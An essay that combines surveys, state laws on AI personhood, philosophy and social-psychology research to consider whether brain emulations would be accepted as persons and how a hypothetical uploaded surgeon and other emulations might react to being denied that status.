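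In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed professional philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the relevant question as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey, and about 1,000 answered this question. The table compares their answers with those to two other questions from the same survey, counting everyone who accepted or leaned toward an answer.

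| Question | Yes | No | Neither | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person survive a teletransporter that rebuilds her from new matter? | 35% | 40% | 25% | 1,576 |
| Does she survive if a digital emulation replaces her brain? | 28% | 54% | 18% | 1,017 |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | 39% | 27% | 34% | about 1,090 |

More than half of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers question about uploading thought it would be death. Respondents were less pessimistic about the teletransporter, although it also destroys the brain. The teletransporter leaves the traveler with a living body, so some philosophers may be more troubled by running on chips than by being copied. The comparison is rough because everyone in the survey was asked about the teletransporter, but only a random sixth were assigned the uploading question. Most of the other answers about uploading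 came from philosophers who volunteered for extra questions.

A philosopher who answers "death" may still think the emulation is a person, but a new one who remembers Helena's life after Helena has died. The question about AI is more closely related to personhood, and more philosophers answered yes than no. But it covers every kind of future AI, and someone who doubts that a better chatbot could feel anything might think differently about a copy of a working brain.

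### Debts, fears and moral concern

Ordinary people are more evenly divided about whether identity follows the mind. *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (Hamm, 2023) describes a study by UC Santa Barbara psychologist John Protzko and his colleagues. They told people about a debtor who suddenly died, but whose brain surgeons saved by transplanting it into a new body. About a third said identity and the debt followed the body, about a third said they followed the mind, and others split the debt between the two.

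The researchers gave the same stories to accountants, lawyers and bankers, expecting their education to make them favor the brain. Instead, they were even more likely than other people to leave the debt with the body, even when it had someone else's brain. These professions would handle an emulation's first paperwork, so this is a bad sign for Helena. But the transplant stories leave a body to hold responsible, and a destructive scan may not. If Helena's mortgage belongs to a body that no longer exists, the bank can pursue only her estate, so its lawyers might soon argue that the emulation owes the debt.

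Other researchers have studied who approves of uploading. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues cite research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve, while religiosity may have the opposite effect. According to Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain*, Laakasuo's team also found more approval among people with more exposure to science fiction. People who disapproved of suicide were also more likely to approve, presumably because they saw uploading as a way to avoid dying. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to disapprove, even though uploading has nothing to do with sex. If disgust is part of the reason, better arguments may not change their minds.

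People can disapprove of a procedure without rejecting the person it produces. The Catholic Church condemns in vitro fertilization but baptizes children conceived through it, and it could treat Helena the same way. Family members might be the easiest to win over. Thornton and Lang, in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, found that the main benefit the public saw in uploading was staying connected to loved ones. The public also worried that uploading would widen the gap between the privileged and the disadvantaged, so strangers might resent an emulation as someone who had paid to escape death.

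The Sentience Institute's survey of American adults comes closest to measuring concern for emulations themselves. In 2021, the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* found an average moral concern score of 3.33 for "exact digital copies of human brains" and lower scores for at least some other kinds of AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports an average of 2.94 for AI in general in the 2024 wave. Copies of brains therefore probably receive more sympathy than most machines, though the two figures are three years apart.

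In the 2024 wave, 66 percent of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. In a parallel sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, 57 percent did. The Prolific sample also felt less moral concern for AI, and differences in demographics and experience with AI explained only about 4 percent of that gap. Much of the research on attitudes to digital minds uses Prolific, so it may understate both the wider public's concern for these minds and its support for preventing their creation.

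Someone can want to ban sentient AIs and still care about how they are treated, since she may want the ban to keep them from suffering. In a 2021 survey, 82 percent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately hurt them. In 2023, 71 percent said that sentient AIs deserved respect, but only 38 percent supported legal rights for them. Many people think of animals in roughly this way, as beings that should be treated kindly but cannot own property or vote.

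The 2021 wave was more discouraging for emulations, with 58 percent of respondents supporting a ban on sentient AI, 63 percent on AI-enhanced humans and 65 percent on robot-human hybrids. Respondents seem to have been at least as uneasy about mixing humans with machines as about sentient machines, and many would see an emulation as a mixture. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a separate survey of 1,099 American adults, found general opposition to uploading. It also found that people who saw AI as more threatening tended to care less about how it was treated. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that emulations people feared would have more trouble winning acceptance than those people pitied.

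### What the law says about artificial intelligence

Idaho and Utah have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute bars it for artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI and other things, including land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers.

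Legislators almost certainly weren't thinking about emulations when they listed AI with rivers and planets, none of which had ever been a person, but the wording might still cover emulations. Idaho's one-sentence rule doesn't define artificial intelligence. A judge could take the term to mean any software that performs tasks that normally require intelligence, which would include Helena's emulation. Or the judge could take it to mean intelligence that people designed, which would exclude her, because engineers would have copied her mind without designing it. Her opponents could then argue that the rule still applies because a computer is an inanimate object.

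The Ohio bill defines AI as software, machines or systems that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning and problem solving. An emulation seems to fit this definition easily. Her lawyers could argue that emulating a brain's internal processes is different from simulating its outputs, but a court might not let so much depend on a distinction the drafters probably never considered. The bill's declaration that AI is nonsentient would be worse for her, because it would deny by law the sentience she would want to prove.

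The emulation's best argument in Idaho might be that she is still Helena, who was a legal person before the scan, so the state wouldn't have to grant her anything. The argument works only if a court accepts that Helena survived, which most philosophers with an opinion on the matter deny. American states also generally treat a person as dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, and a destructive scan would cause that. In Utah the argument would probably fail anyway, because the ban covers recognizing personhood as well as granting it.

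### Reasons for refusing

The most common philosophical objection is that an emulation is not the same person as the original. An Oxford Uehiro Centre article argues this by imagining that a company makes two emulations from a scan of one person, Helena. If both were Helena, they would be the same person, and one could not die while the other went on living. Since one could, they cannot both be Helena. The article compares this to an early embryo that splits into identical twins, neither of which is the same individual as the embryo.

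The comparison with twins supports the personhood of emulations more than it undermines it, because nobody doubts that twins are persons. At most, the argument implies that Helena would lose her house and her marriage. It is also weaker when there is only one emulation, since she could reasonably ask why her survival should depend on whether somebody made a second copy. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that emulation can be a form of survival, much like waking from a coma.

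Doubt about whether emulations are conscious is a more serious threat to their acceptance, because many people would not regard a mind that feels nothing as a person. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, because consciousness depends on the right computational processes and not on the material that carries them out. They add that a plausible theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it. By that standard, the case for emulations being conscious is strong, because whatever process in Helena's brain makes her say that her coffee smells good would make her emulation say so too.

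Critics can reject the standard. Bostrom and Shulman use it to exclude integrated information theory, which they say allows a system to have any degree of consciousness whatever its psychological functions. Someone who accepts that theory could agree that the emulation behaves exactly like Helena and still believe that it feels nothing, and no conversation with the emulation would disprove that belief. Chatbots may make the problem worse by getting people used to software that talks about its feelings. An emulation's testimony would be better evidence than a chatbot's, because it would come from a copy of the processes behind the original person's testimony, but a stranger reading the two on a screen might not see the difference.

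Voting is the most practical worry, because a rich supporter of one side could swing a close election by making many copies of a loyal emulation. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life if it went to the digital minds, which would be a powerful reason to favor them when energy was scarce. Biological humans could lose out badly under rules that counted everyone equally, so they would have a motive for not counting emulations at all.

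Neither problem would arise with the first emulations. They would need so many chips that nobody would run one just to gain a vote, and keeping one alive would cost far more than keeping a human alive. The danger is that lawmakers will give the first few dozen emulations rules designed for a population of billions.

These worries are also about equal votes and equal shares, not about whether an emulation is a person, since someone can be a person without having a vote, as children are. Bostrom and Shulman say that beings with equal moral status needn't be treated equally in every respect, and that copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. Giving all of Helena's copies a single shared vote would be fair enough on the day of copying, but after a calendar week at 1,000 times human speed, each copy would have lived about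 19 more years, and they would be different adults.

### Reasons for accepting

Bostrom and Shulman make their positive case with two tentative principles. The first is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they run on different substrates. The second is that this also holds if they differ only in how they came to exist. The principles would rule out treating Helena's emulation as a lesser being because it runs on chips or because a company made it from a scan.

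Both principles depend on a condition about conscious experience. Someone who thinks that the emulation feels nothing can accept both and still refuse to treat it as a person, so the principles will persuade only people who already accept that emulations are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman also mention a possible exception, based on the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's view that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for pets and babies. That exception would favor emulations over many other digital minds, because a new AI might have no family, while Helena's emulation would have a husband and a mother who might still claim her as theirs.

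Bamford and Danaher give such relationships a much larger role, since they hold that Helena's survival depends largely on other people. They distinguish two ways in which society can make something what it is. Society can cause the thing to have its features, as when people design and build a wristwatch. Society can also be part of what it means to be that thing. A banknote, for example, is money only as long as people treat it as money.

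If Helena's identity is like the watch, other people help to keep it going. Phone calls from her mother, shifts at the hospital and arguments with her husband would give the emulation daily occasions to be Helena, and without them she would gradually become someone else. This is plausible and requires little philosophy. If her identity is like money, other people's belief that she is Helena partly makes it true. Only this stronger claim would allow a community to overrule the argument about the two copies.

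The comparison with the Dalai Lamas works well partly because Tibetan Buddhists have an accepted way of deciding who the successor is. But recognition doesn't always produce agreement. Since 1995 there have been two rival claimants to the title of Panchen Lama, another major Tibetan lineage, one recognized by the Dalai Lama and the other backed by the Chinese government. Helena's husband and her church could disagree in the same way, and a theory that bases identity on shared belief doesn't clearly settle such disagreements.

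The theory also seems to make acceptance too easy. Suppose a grieving family comes to believe that a chatbot trained on Helena's diary is Helena. If belief is all that matters, they can't be mistaken, but most people would say they are. Danaher also has doubts about the theory, and thinks a hermit who had never met anyone would still have some identity, although a very thin one.

Even if believing that an emulation is the original person doesn't make it true, the belief will affect how others treat her. Bamford and Danaher think that the choice of procedure can make the belief easier to sustain. The proposals they describe include scanning the brain of someone who has died and gradually replacing a living brain's parts with synthetic ones. Gradual replacement would probably be much more convincing to a family, because there would be no death certificate and no funeral. It might also convince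 the people in Protzko's study who thought that identity stays with the body, since the body would still be there.

### A person but not a human

The best arguments for treating an emulation as a person do little to show that it is human. Bostrom and Shulman's principles protect any mind with the right functions and experience, including an AI built from scratch. If Helena's emulation won rights on those grounds, it would do so as a "digital mind", a category that includes AIs but not its own mother. Bamford and Danaher instead call an emulation a "synthetic human", as opposed to a "biological human", which still classes it as a kind of human.

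Whether emulations are called human could have legal consequences. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins with "All human beings", and emulations accepted as persons but not as humans might have to rely on separate laws for digital minds, which a legislature could write more narrowly and repeal more easily. Many biological humans might still think this arrangement generous. It would let them protect emulations from cruelty while capping emulations' votes and keeping the word "human" for themselves.

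Helena's emulation could then have a bank account, a lawyer and legal protection against deletion. It would also have to show papers stating that it was a digital person whenever it signed a lease, saw a doctor or crossed a border.

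## How being denied personhood changes group identity

Suppose Helena wakes up as software in a country whose courts refuse to treat her as a person. The hospital cannot employ her, her bank closes her account, and the civil registry lists her as dead. This refusal could change whom she counts as "us". She might feel closer to other emulations because they share her trouble, or she might insist more strongly that she is human. Research on people who face discrimination gives some support to both possibilities.

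### The rejection-identification model

Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, proposed the rejection-identification model. In this model, a person concludes that others reject her because of her group and will keep doing so. This harms her well-being, partly because the people rejecting her hold most of the power and prestige. Since she can't win their acceptance, she identifies more strongly with her own group, which does accept her, and belonging to it restores some of the well-being she lost. She also becomes more hostile to the group that rejected her.

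Rejection changes group identity only if it seems lasting. Someone turned down by a single bigot can blame the bigot and keep her self-esteem. But if she expects the same attitude at the bank, the clinic and her next job interview, blaming prejudice gives her little comfort, because she cannot change the trait people are prejudiced against.

Branscombe and colleagues tested the model on 139 African Americans with an average age of 22. About half were psychology students, and the rest came from a Black student union, churches and similar organizations. They read descriptions of ten ambiguous events and estimated how much racial prejudice would be to blame if each happened to them. The average estimate was 47 percent for a boss who criticized their work and 82 percent for an estate agent who showed them homes only in Black neighborhoods. They also answered questions about past discrimination,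 their attachment to their ethnic group, their feelings about white people and their well-being.

The researchers then estimated all the links together, using data from 130 of the participants. People who saw more prejudice identified more with their ethnic group, and people who identified more felt better, but this only partly made up for the harm linked to seeing prejudice. Counting both effects, someone one standard deviation above average in seeing prejudice would be about a quarter of a standard deviation below average in personal well-being.

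In the simple correlations, past discrimination correlated at 0.26 with group identification, while expecting future prejudice correlated at only 0.09, which could easily be chance. Both correlated at 0.43 with hostility toward white people. If emulations reacted the same way, being denied personhood would lead more reliably to hostility toward biological humans than to solidarity among emulations.

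Identifying with a group can comfort people who face discrimination, but the first emulation would have no other emulations to share the problem with. Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues polled African immigrants and found that those who felt they had personally suffered discrimination had lower self-esteem, while those who thought their whole group suffered it had higher self-esteem. The researchers suggest that people who see their whole group as a target feel less alone.

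### Whether rejection really comes first

As with the survey of disability and stigma, people who already care about their group may simply notice more slights. Branscombe and colleagues checked this possibility statistically and found almost no effect, but they had only one set of answers to work with. They cite better evidence about cause from an experiment by Jetten and others, in which people with body piercings who were led to expect discrimination came to identify more with others who had piercings. Piercing is also a bodily change that people choose, as some emulations would have chosen uploading.

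Researchers who follow people over time have reached different conclusions about whether discrimination strengthens group identity or group identity leads people to report more discrimination. Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012), in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*, followed 113 international students for two years and concluded that discrimination led to identification and not the reverse. *Examining the Temporal Order of Ethnic Identity and Perceived Discrimination* supported the opposite order among 302 Hispanic immigrant adolescents in Miami and Los Angeles, where those who were exploring their ethnic identity more went on to report more discrimination. Del Toro, Hughes and Way (2021), in *Inter-Relations Between Ethnic-Racial Discrimination and Ethnic-Racial Identity Among Early Adolescents*, found influence in both directions among 387 children,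 who were 11 or 12 at the start. *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents’ Acculturation Profiles of Identification* covered 1,016 minority students in Germany. Those who reported more discrimination had different identities to begin with, but discrimination did not predict whose identity would change later.

The newest of these studies is the hardest to reconcile with the model. In *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination*, Karataş, Vietze and colleagues (2026) questioned 280 ethnic minority adolescents in Italy three times over about three months. Those who reported more discrimination by other young people later felt worse about their own ethnic group, and those who felt worse about their group later reported more discrimination. Rejection seems to have worsened their feelings about the group that the model expects to comfort them.

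These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Ramos and colleagues found that discrimination specifically affected the cognitive side of identification, roughly how much a person thinks of herself as a member, while Karataş and colleagues measured how people feel about being members. Rejection could make Helena think of herself first as an emulation and also dislike being one. Age may matter too, since Helena would resemble an adult student abroad more than a 14-year-old at school, although the study of students abroad had only 113 participants.

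Most of the adolescent studies also share a weakness. *The Socialization of Perceived Discrimination in Ethnic Minority Groups* warns that their usual method, the cross-lagged panel model, mixes up lasting differences between people with changes within one person. A boy who has always felt distant from his classmates and has always noticed insults can then look like a boy who became distant because of insults. Estimates of whether the distance or the perceived insults came first are therefore less reliable than the number of studies suggests.

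### Being told that one doesn't belong

Others would be shutting Helena out of a group she was sure she belonged to, whereas nobody told the people in the 1999 study that they weren't African American. *Where Are You Really From?* (Cheryan and Monin, 2005) calls this kind of exclusion identity denial and reports five studies of it among Asian Americans. Other people see Asian Americans as less American, and Asian Americans know it, but they do not describe themselves as any less American than white Americans do. An article in the student newspaper The Black and White, also titled *Where are you really from?*, reports that in the research, 18 percent of Asian Americans said people had mistaken them for foreigners, compared with 6 percent of white Americans.

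When someone questioned whether they were American, the Asian Americans in these studies showed off their knowledge of American culture and claimed to take part in more American customs, rather than retreating into the identity others had assigned them. If Helena reacted this way to being told she was not human, she would at first insist more strongly that she was. She might talk more about her childhood and her mother's cooking, and go to Mass more often than she did when she had a body.

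Her evidence would be weaker than theirs, though. An Asian American's knowledge of baseball gives people some reason to think she grew up in the United States, but an emulation's knowledge of human childhood might sound like any chatbot's. The most natural reply to identity denial could therefore fail even if the emulation were telling the truth. Nobody has studied what people do after such a reply has failed for years.

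### Turning away from the larger group

Emulated minds that are denied personhood may stop wanting to belong to the larger group. Jasinskaja-Lahti, Liebkind and Solheim (2009), among others, extended the rejection-identification model to include this reaction. Researchers call it disidentification when a person actively distances herself from that group.

Fleischmann, Leszczensky and Pink (2019), in *Identity threat and identity multiplicity among minority youth*, tested the idea at nine German schools. They surveyed more than 1,000 students from migrant families three times, nine months apart, starting when the students were about 13. Students who reported more discrimination felt less German nine months later, but feeling less German didn't lead them to report more discrimination.

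The effect was small over any one interval. The estimates imply that a student who said other young people "often" insulted or mistreated her over her family's origins would score about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale of feeling German than a similar student who said they never did. If the mistreatment continued at the same level and the estimates held, the gap would grow toward 0.6 points. An emulation under a permanent law would also face continuing mistreatment.

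Discrimination weakened the students' German identity but did not directly change how attached they felt to their ethnic group or religion. It may have made them more religious indirectly, since students who felt less German later became more religious, but the full path from discrimination to religion fell just short of statistical significance. If Brazil disowned Helena and the Church did not, she might become a more devout Catholic without feeling any closer to other emulations.

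On average, students' identification as German was either weakly and positively correlated with their attachment to an ethnic group or a religion, or uncorrelated with it. The identities were less compatible among students who reported discrimination. By analogy, identifying as an emulation need not conflict with identifying as human until other people insist that the two are incompatible.

### Returning the judgment

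People can also come to believe that another group sees theirs as less than human, which psychologists call metadehumanization. A law like the one proposed in Ohio would give an emulation explicit grounds for this belief by declaring her nonsentient.

In the experiment described in *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, about 200 people with memories of war were led to think either that the other side saw their group as fully human or that it did not. Those in the second condition dehumanized the other side much more, averaging 5.56 against 3.30. The experiment had no neutral condition, so the gap may come from being insulted, being respected, or both. Reassurance also helped less for people with the most disturbing memories, so its effect on emulations might depend on how badly humans had already treated them.

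Weak groups dehumanize their opponents, as strong groups do. In *The enemy as animal*, Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war and found similar, extreme levels of open dehumanization on both sides, despite the great difference in power. Depending on biological humans for electricity would not stop the first emulations from holding them in contempt. The levels in the survey are probably far higher than a legal dispute would produce, because war is much harsher than being refused a passport.

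Emulations who are denied personhood might express their contempt by denying the humanity of biological humans. *Apology and Its Acceptance* summarizes a theory that people on the losing side of a conflict come to see the stronger side as machines without feelings. It also cites research in which people excluded from a group were more likely to deny the humanity of those who excluded them. An emulation whose relatives stopped answering her messages might decide that they were the cold and mechanical ones.

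Some people who are treated as less than human come to see themselves that way. *Metadehumanization and Self-dehumanization are Linked to Reduced Drinking Refusal Self-Efficacy* reports that patients with severe alcohol problems who felt dehumanized, by others or by themselves, had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Helena might also come to see herself as less than a person, particularly if she had doubted before the scan that software could be one.

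### Losing a status one used to have

Most of this evidence comes from people who grew up as members of a minority. Helena would have spent decades with nobody questioning her humanity, which could make her react more strongly. Branscombe and colleagues describe three experiments by Ruggiero and Major in which members of high-status groups were quicker to blame prejudice for a failure than members of low-status groups. They suggest that blaming prejudice does little harm to members of dominant groups, because they rarely meet it and can treat each case as an exception. Helena would still have that readiness to see unfairness, but she would now meet it regularly.

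Her earlier life could also slow her identification with other emulations, because she would still feel attached to the people denying her personhood. In *Perceived discrimination and ethnic affirmation*, Derlan, Umaña-Taylor and colleagues followed 205 Mexican-origin adolescent mothers in the United States. Among those most oriented to mainstream American culture, discrimination led to less positive feelings about being Mexican. In *Minority goals for interaction with the majority*, Ramos, Jetten and colleagues propose that rejection sustains minority identity mainly in people who want distance from the majority. A new emulation would probably want to stay close to biological humans, so being denied personhood might at first make her ashamed of being an emulation rather than loyal to other emulations.

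International students offer a partial parallel, since many belonged to the majority at home and became outsiders as adults. *Constructing a minority group identity out of shared rejection* (Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe, 2002) examines how such students form a new group. They came from different countries and had little in common except how their hosts saw them. Emulations of people from different countries might come together in the same way. But the students knew when they would go home, and they were still citizens there.

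Losing citizenship would be a closer match, and there is at least one large historical case. During the Second World War, the United States confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent in camps, most of them American citizens. After Congress made it possible in 1944 to give up citizenship on American soil, more than 5,000 did so, and most of them later asked for it back. Some had acted under pressure from militant fellow prisoners, or for fear that the government would separate their families. Japanese Americans had also faced much discrimination before the war. The episode suggests that people who lose their standing may renounce a country while still wanting to belong to it, so an emulation who angrily declared that she was no longer human might later change her mind.

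### Copies that never knew acceptance

A copy of Helena made ten years after the law had settled against personhood for emulations would never have lived as an accepted emulation. Whether she felt a loss would depend mostly on which saved version she came from. A copy of the original scan would remember being a respected surgeon the day before and would experience the refusal as new, as the first Helena did. A copy of a version saved after years of refusal would wake up already aggrieved.

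The date of the scan would also matter. People scanned before the law existed would expect to keep their legal status as persons and might see its removal as a betrayal. People scanned afterward would know what they were giving up. Some would accept the loss in exchange for a longer life, but others, such as dying patients with no alternative, would not feel that they had chosen it.

Studies of migrants' children can't settle the matter. Karataş and colleagues found the same pattern among adolescents born in Italy and those born elsewhere, which suggests that rejection can hurt without memories of another life. But only about 66 of the 280 were born abroad, too few to detect any but a large difference between the groups. In the German schools, children whose families had arrived longer ago felt more German and, by the third generation, reported less discrimination, but copies would have no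 later generations.

Unlike the first emulation, later copies would find other emulations who already had a name for the problem and perhaps an organization to deal with it. This could lead them to identify with other emulations as a group sooner, even if being denied personhood shocked them less. The people running the copies could also influence this by continuing to copy from a version saved before the resentment began.

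### What would break the chain

Branscombe and colleagues cite work by Abelson and others showing that people respond as individuals when they think discrimination comes from isolated culprits, and as a group when they think it comes from many members of the other side. If one bank manager turned Helena away while other banks welcomed her, she would see him as an isolated case. Exceptions in her favor might have a similar effect. If the hospital gave her back her old job because she was Helena, but refused other emulations, she would have less reason to see their exclusion as her own.

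Being denied personhood also wouldn't strengthen an emulated person's group identity if she thought the denial was fair. According to *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?*, discrimination strengthens ties within a group especially when people see it as unjustified. In one experiment that Branscombe and colleagues describe, overweight women rejected by an attractive man blamed their weight and felt worse than other women did, apparently because they thought he had a right to reject them for it. African Americans in a preliminary test for the 1999 study rated the legitimacy of the treatment in the ten scenarios at only 1.87 out of 5.

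Some emulations would accept being denied personhood. A faithful emulation of a philosopher who thought that uploading is death would wake up believing that the original person was gone, and might think it right for the heirs to inherit the original's house. Caplan's docile emulations, if anyone made them, might accept much more. This acceptance would keep such emulations from uniting against biological humans, but it would also leave them without the comfort that a group provides.

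Recognition by some countries could weaken the chain, because emulations could direct their blame at the places that excluded them. If Brazil accepted Helena as a person and Utah did not, she could resent Utah and still feel that humanity had a place for her. Fleischmann and colleagues mention a comparison of Muslim minorities in five European cities, which found that minority identity went together with attachment to the city and nation in Brussels but conflicted with it in Amsterdam and Stockholm. Emulations under different laws could likewise develop different loyalties. But emulations in Utah would see from a ruling in Brazil that recognition was possible, and they might then find their own exclusion harder to accept as fair.

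Emulations' speed would complicate any attempt at repair. The model's predictions depend on whether rejection looks permanent, and emulations would judge that by their own sense of time. A legislature that corrected a bad law in two years would be quick by its own standards, but a fast emulation might have given up on the legislature long before then.

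## What low-status emulations would do: leave, redefine the group, or compete

An emulation who learned that people looked down on emulations might hide what she was, take pride in it, or campaign for a better position. Tajfel and Turner called these responses individual mobility, social creativity and social competition, and tried to work out when people would choose each. They defined a group's status as its rank when people compare it with other groups on something they value. Status usually goes with money and power, but people may despise a rich group or admire a poor one.

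### Three strategies and three beliefs

People who choose individual mobility try to leave their group for one with higher status, or at least to distance themselves from their own. They may do well, but their original group's status stays as low as before.

People who choose social creativity stay in their group and change how they compare it with others. In an experiment by Lemaine, children given worse hut-building materials than a rival group turned their attention to what they had built around the hut. People can also reverse the value of a trait, as the slogan "Black is beautiful" did, or compare themselves with a group that is worse off.

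People who choose social competition try to overturn the ranking. Because rank usually depends on jobs, wealth or power, this tends to bring them into conflict with the dominant group.

The choice depends on whether people think that individuals can move into the higher group (permeability), that the ranking is fair (legitimacy) and that it will last (stability). Someone unhappy with her group's rank will probably try to leave if she thinks talent, work or luck could get her into the higher group, and she will feel less attached to the people she hopes to leave. If she thinks she is stuck, she will tend to accept a ranking that seems fair and fixed, or look for a comparison that makes her group look better, but she will tend to compete if the ranking seems both unfair and open to change.

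| What an emulation believes | Likely response | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can leave | Individual mobility | Pass as biological, or buy more speed |
| Nobody can leave, and the ranking is fair and fixed | Social creativity or acceptance | Take pride in a long life, or compare herself with AIs |
| Nobody can leave, and the ranking is unfair and could change | Social competition | Demand votes, wages or ownership |

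Tajfel and Turner were less definite about mixed cases, such as a ranking that seems unfair but impossible to change. They illustrated stability with two football teams that finish first and second in a league. Nobody disputes which team won, but the runners-up remain rivals because another season is coming.

Bettencourt (2010), in *The Importance of Status Legitimacy for Intergroup Attitudes*, describes how beliefs of this kind changed in South Africa. As Black South Africans became better educated and more aware of how poor their group was compared with white South Africans, they began to see the system as unfair. Organizations such as the United Democratic Front then realized that a different system was possible and called for collective action to achieve it. Emulations would probably reach that point sooner, since each would have the education of the person it was copied from and would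 remember a time when the law treated it as a person.

### What happens when promotion ends

In 1990, Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam published an experiment on how closed a high-status group must be before outsiders protest together. Participants started in a low-status group and took a test to enter a high-status one. All of them learned that they had failed, but the experimenters varied how open the higher group was. Some participants thought that anyone with a good enough score could enter. Others heard that a quota limited entry, in one condition to 2 percent of their group, or that nobody from their group could enter. Only participants who faced a completely closed group favored disruptive collective protest. When even 2 percent could enter, people who objected preferred to do so individually.

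In later experiments, the few who did get through recognized that the arrangement was unjust, but they behaved much like people who had succeeded in a fair contest. They supported only those members of their old group who accepted their own position or tried to improve it individually and within the rules.

A government could therefore prevent emulations from organizing by recognizing very few of them. If it granted personhood to a few dozen famous scientists and surgeons each year, Helena might put her energy into her own application. If she succeeded, reporters would ask her about the other emulations, and the experiments suggest she would advise patience.

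Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam observed a similar change in a mock prison that they ran with the BBC in 2001 and reported on in 2006. They divided 15 men into guards and prisoners and said at the start that a prisoner might be promoted to guard. Until the promotion on the third day, the prisoners mostly tried to improve their own positions. After the researchers ruled out further promotions, the prisoners came to see themselves as a group and worked together against the guards, who had never agreed on how to use their power. On the sixth day, prisoners broke out of their cell and the guards' regime collapsed.

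The result fits the theory, but it comes from one group of men who knew they were on television. The researchers also brought in a new prisoner with trade-union experience, who suggested that the men could negotiate, so nobody can tell how much effect ending promotion had by itself. The experiment on quotas is better evidence about blocked advancement because it randomly assigned people to different rules, though they had belonged to their group for less than an afternoon.

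### Leaving

Passing as biological would be easiest for an emulation that ran at human speed and dealt with people by text or voice. Helena could take remote work under another name and never mention the scan. She would have to refuse every invitation to meet in person, and a copy of her might apply for the same job. She would also have to avoid other emulations, who might give her away. Tajfel and Turner thought that this kind of individual mobility weakens a low-status group, because its members lose their attachment to one another and with it their sense of common interests.

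People could cross the boundary in only one direction, because a biological human could become an emulation by paying for a scan, but an emulation would need a different technology to return to a living body.

An emulation could rise within emulated society by buying speed, since Hanson expects faster emulations to have more senior jobs. But he also expects near-subsistence wages, which would leave her little to spend on speed. Outside emulated society, a bank would still classify her as an emulation, however fast she ran, so how much status she gained would depend on whose opinion she cared about.

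An outsider could work for a successful copy family or borrow from it, but she could not join it in the strict sense, because its members are the people who remember a certain childhood. An emulation could still rise with her own family. If an employer chose Helena, the low-status surgeon, as the template for a million workers, she and the successful family would be the same person, so her individual mobility would be hard to distinguish from her group's advancement.

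### Redefining what counts

Emulations would have plenty of new things to be proud of. They would never be physically sick, they could back themselves up, and the oldest might have centuries of experience. They could also take pride in being copies. If biological humans used "copy" as an insult, emulations could answer that employers copy only the best workers.

A group has to persuade outsiders to accept its new standard, and Tajfel and Turner expected tension to rise when that standard threatened the dominant group's sense of superiority. Biological humans might not mind emulations taking pride in their memories, but they would probably object to hearing that a life of 80 years was too short to learn much.

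Emulations might benefit most from changing whom they compare themselves with, since few poor groups can persuade themselves that poverty is a virtue. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson says that poverty would hurt emulations less than it hurts people today because most other emulations would be poor too. That is plausible for emulations that mostly meet one another, but it would be less comfort to an emulation who taught biological children and saw every day how they lived.

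Emulations could also compare themselves with AIs built from scratch. An emulation with no vote could tell herself that at least she had been born, had a mother and had once been a citizen. Tajfel and Turner warned that such comparisons can turn into rivalry with another deprived group. They noted that French Canadians, after gaining a more confident identity, seemed more disparaging of other minorities than English Canadians were. Emulations who based their self-respect on not being AIs might oppose any rights for AIs, and in that dispute they would side with biological humans.

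### Competing for votes, wages and ownership

A grievance isn't enough to make people protest. Becker and Tausch list what moves members of disadvantaged groups to do so: a sense of injustice, anger about it, identification with the group and a belief that acting together could work. They add that psychologists have mostly studied peaceful demonstrations, and that sabotage or violence may have different causes.

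Fifty early emulations could feel wronged and angry but have no hope of success, because biological staff would control their computers. A large population of emulations that did nearly all the work could stop the economy by refusing to work. Emulations would therefore become more confident of success as their numbers grew, even if each one was no angrier than before.

An emulation's response would also depend on whether she saw her grievance as her own or her group's. Osborne, Huo and Smith (2014) argue that collective responses to workplace disputes depend especially on employees' feeling that their group is worse off than it should be. If Helena earned less than another emulated surgeon, she would probably ask for a raise. If all emulated surgeons earned less than biological ones, she would have a reason to join a union. Osborne and colleagues also say that people judge their standing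 in an organization by how fairly those in charge treat them, so a hospital that paid its emulations badly but consulted them might have less trouble than one that paid them a little more and ignored them.

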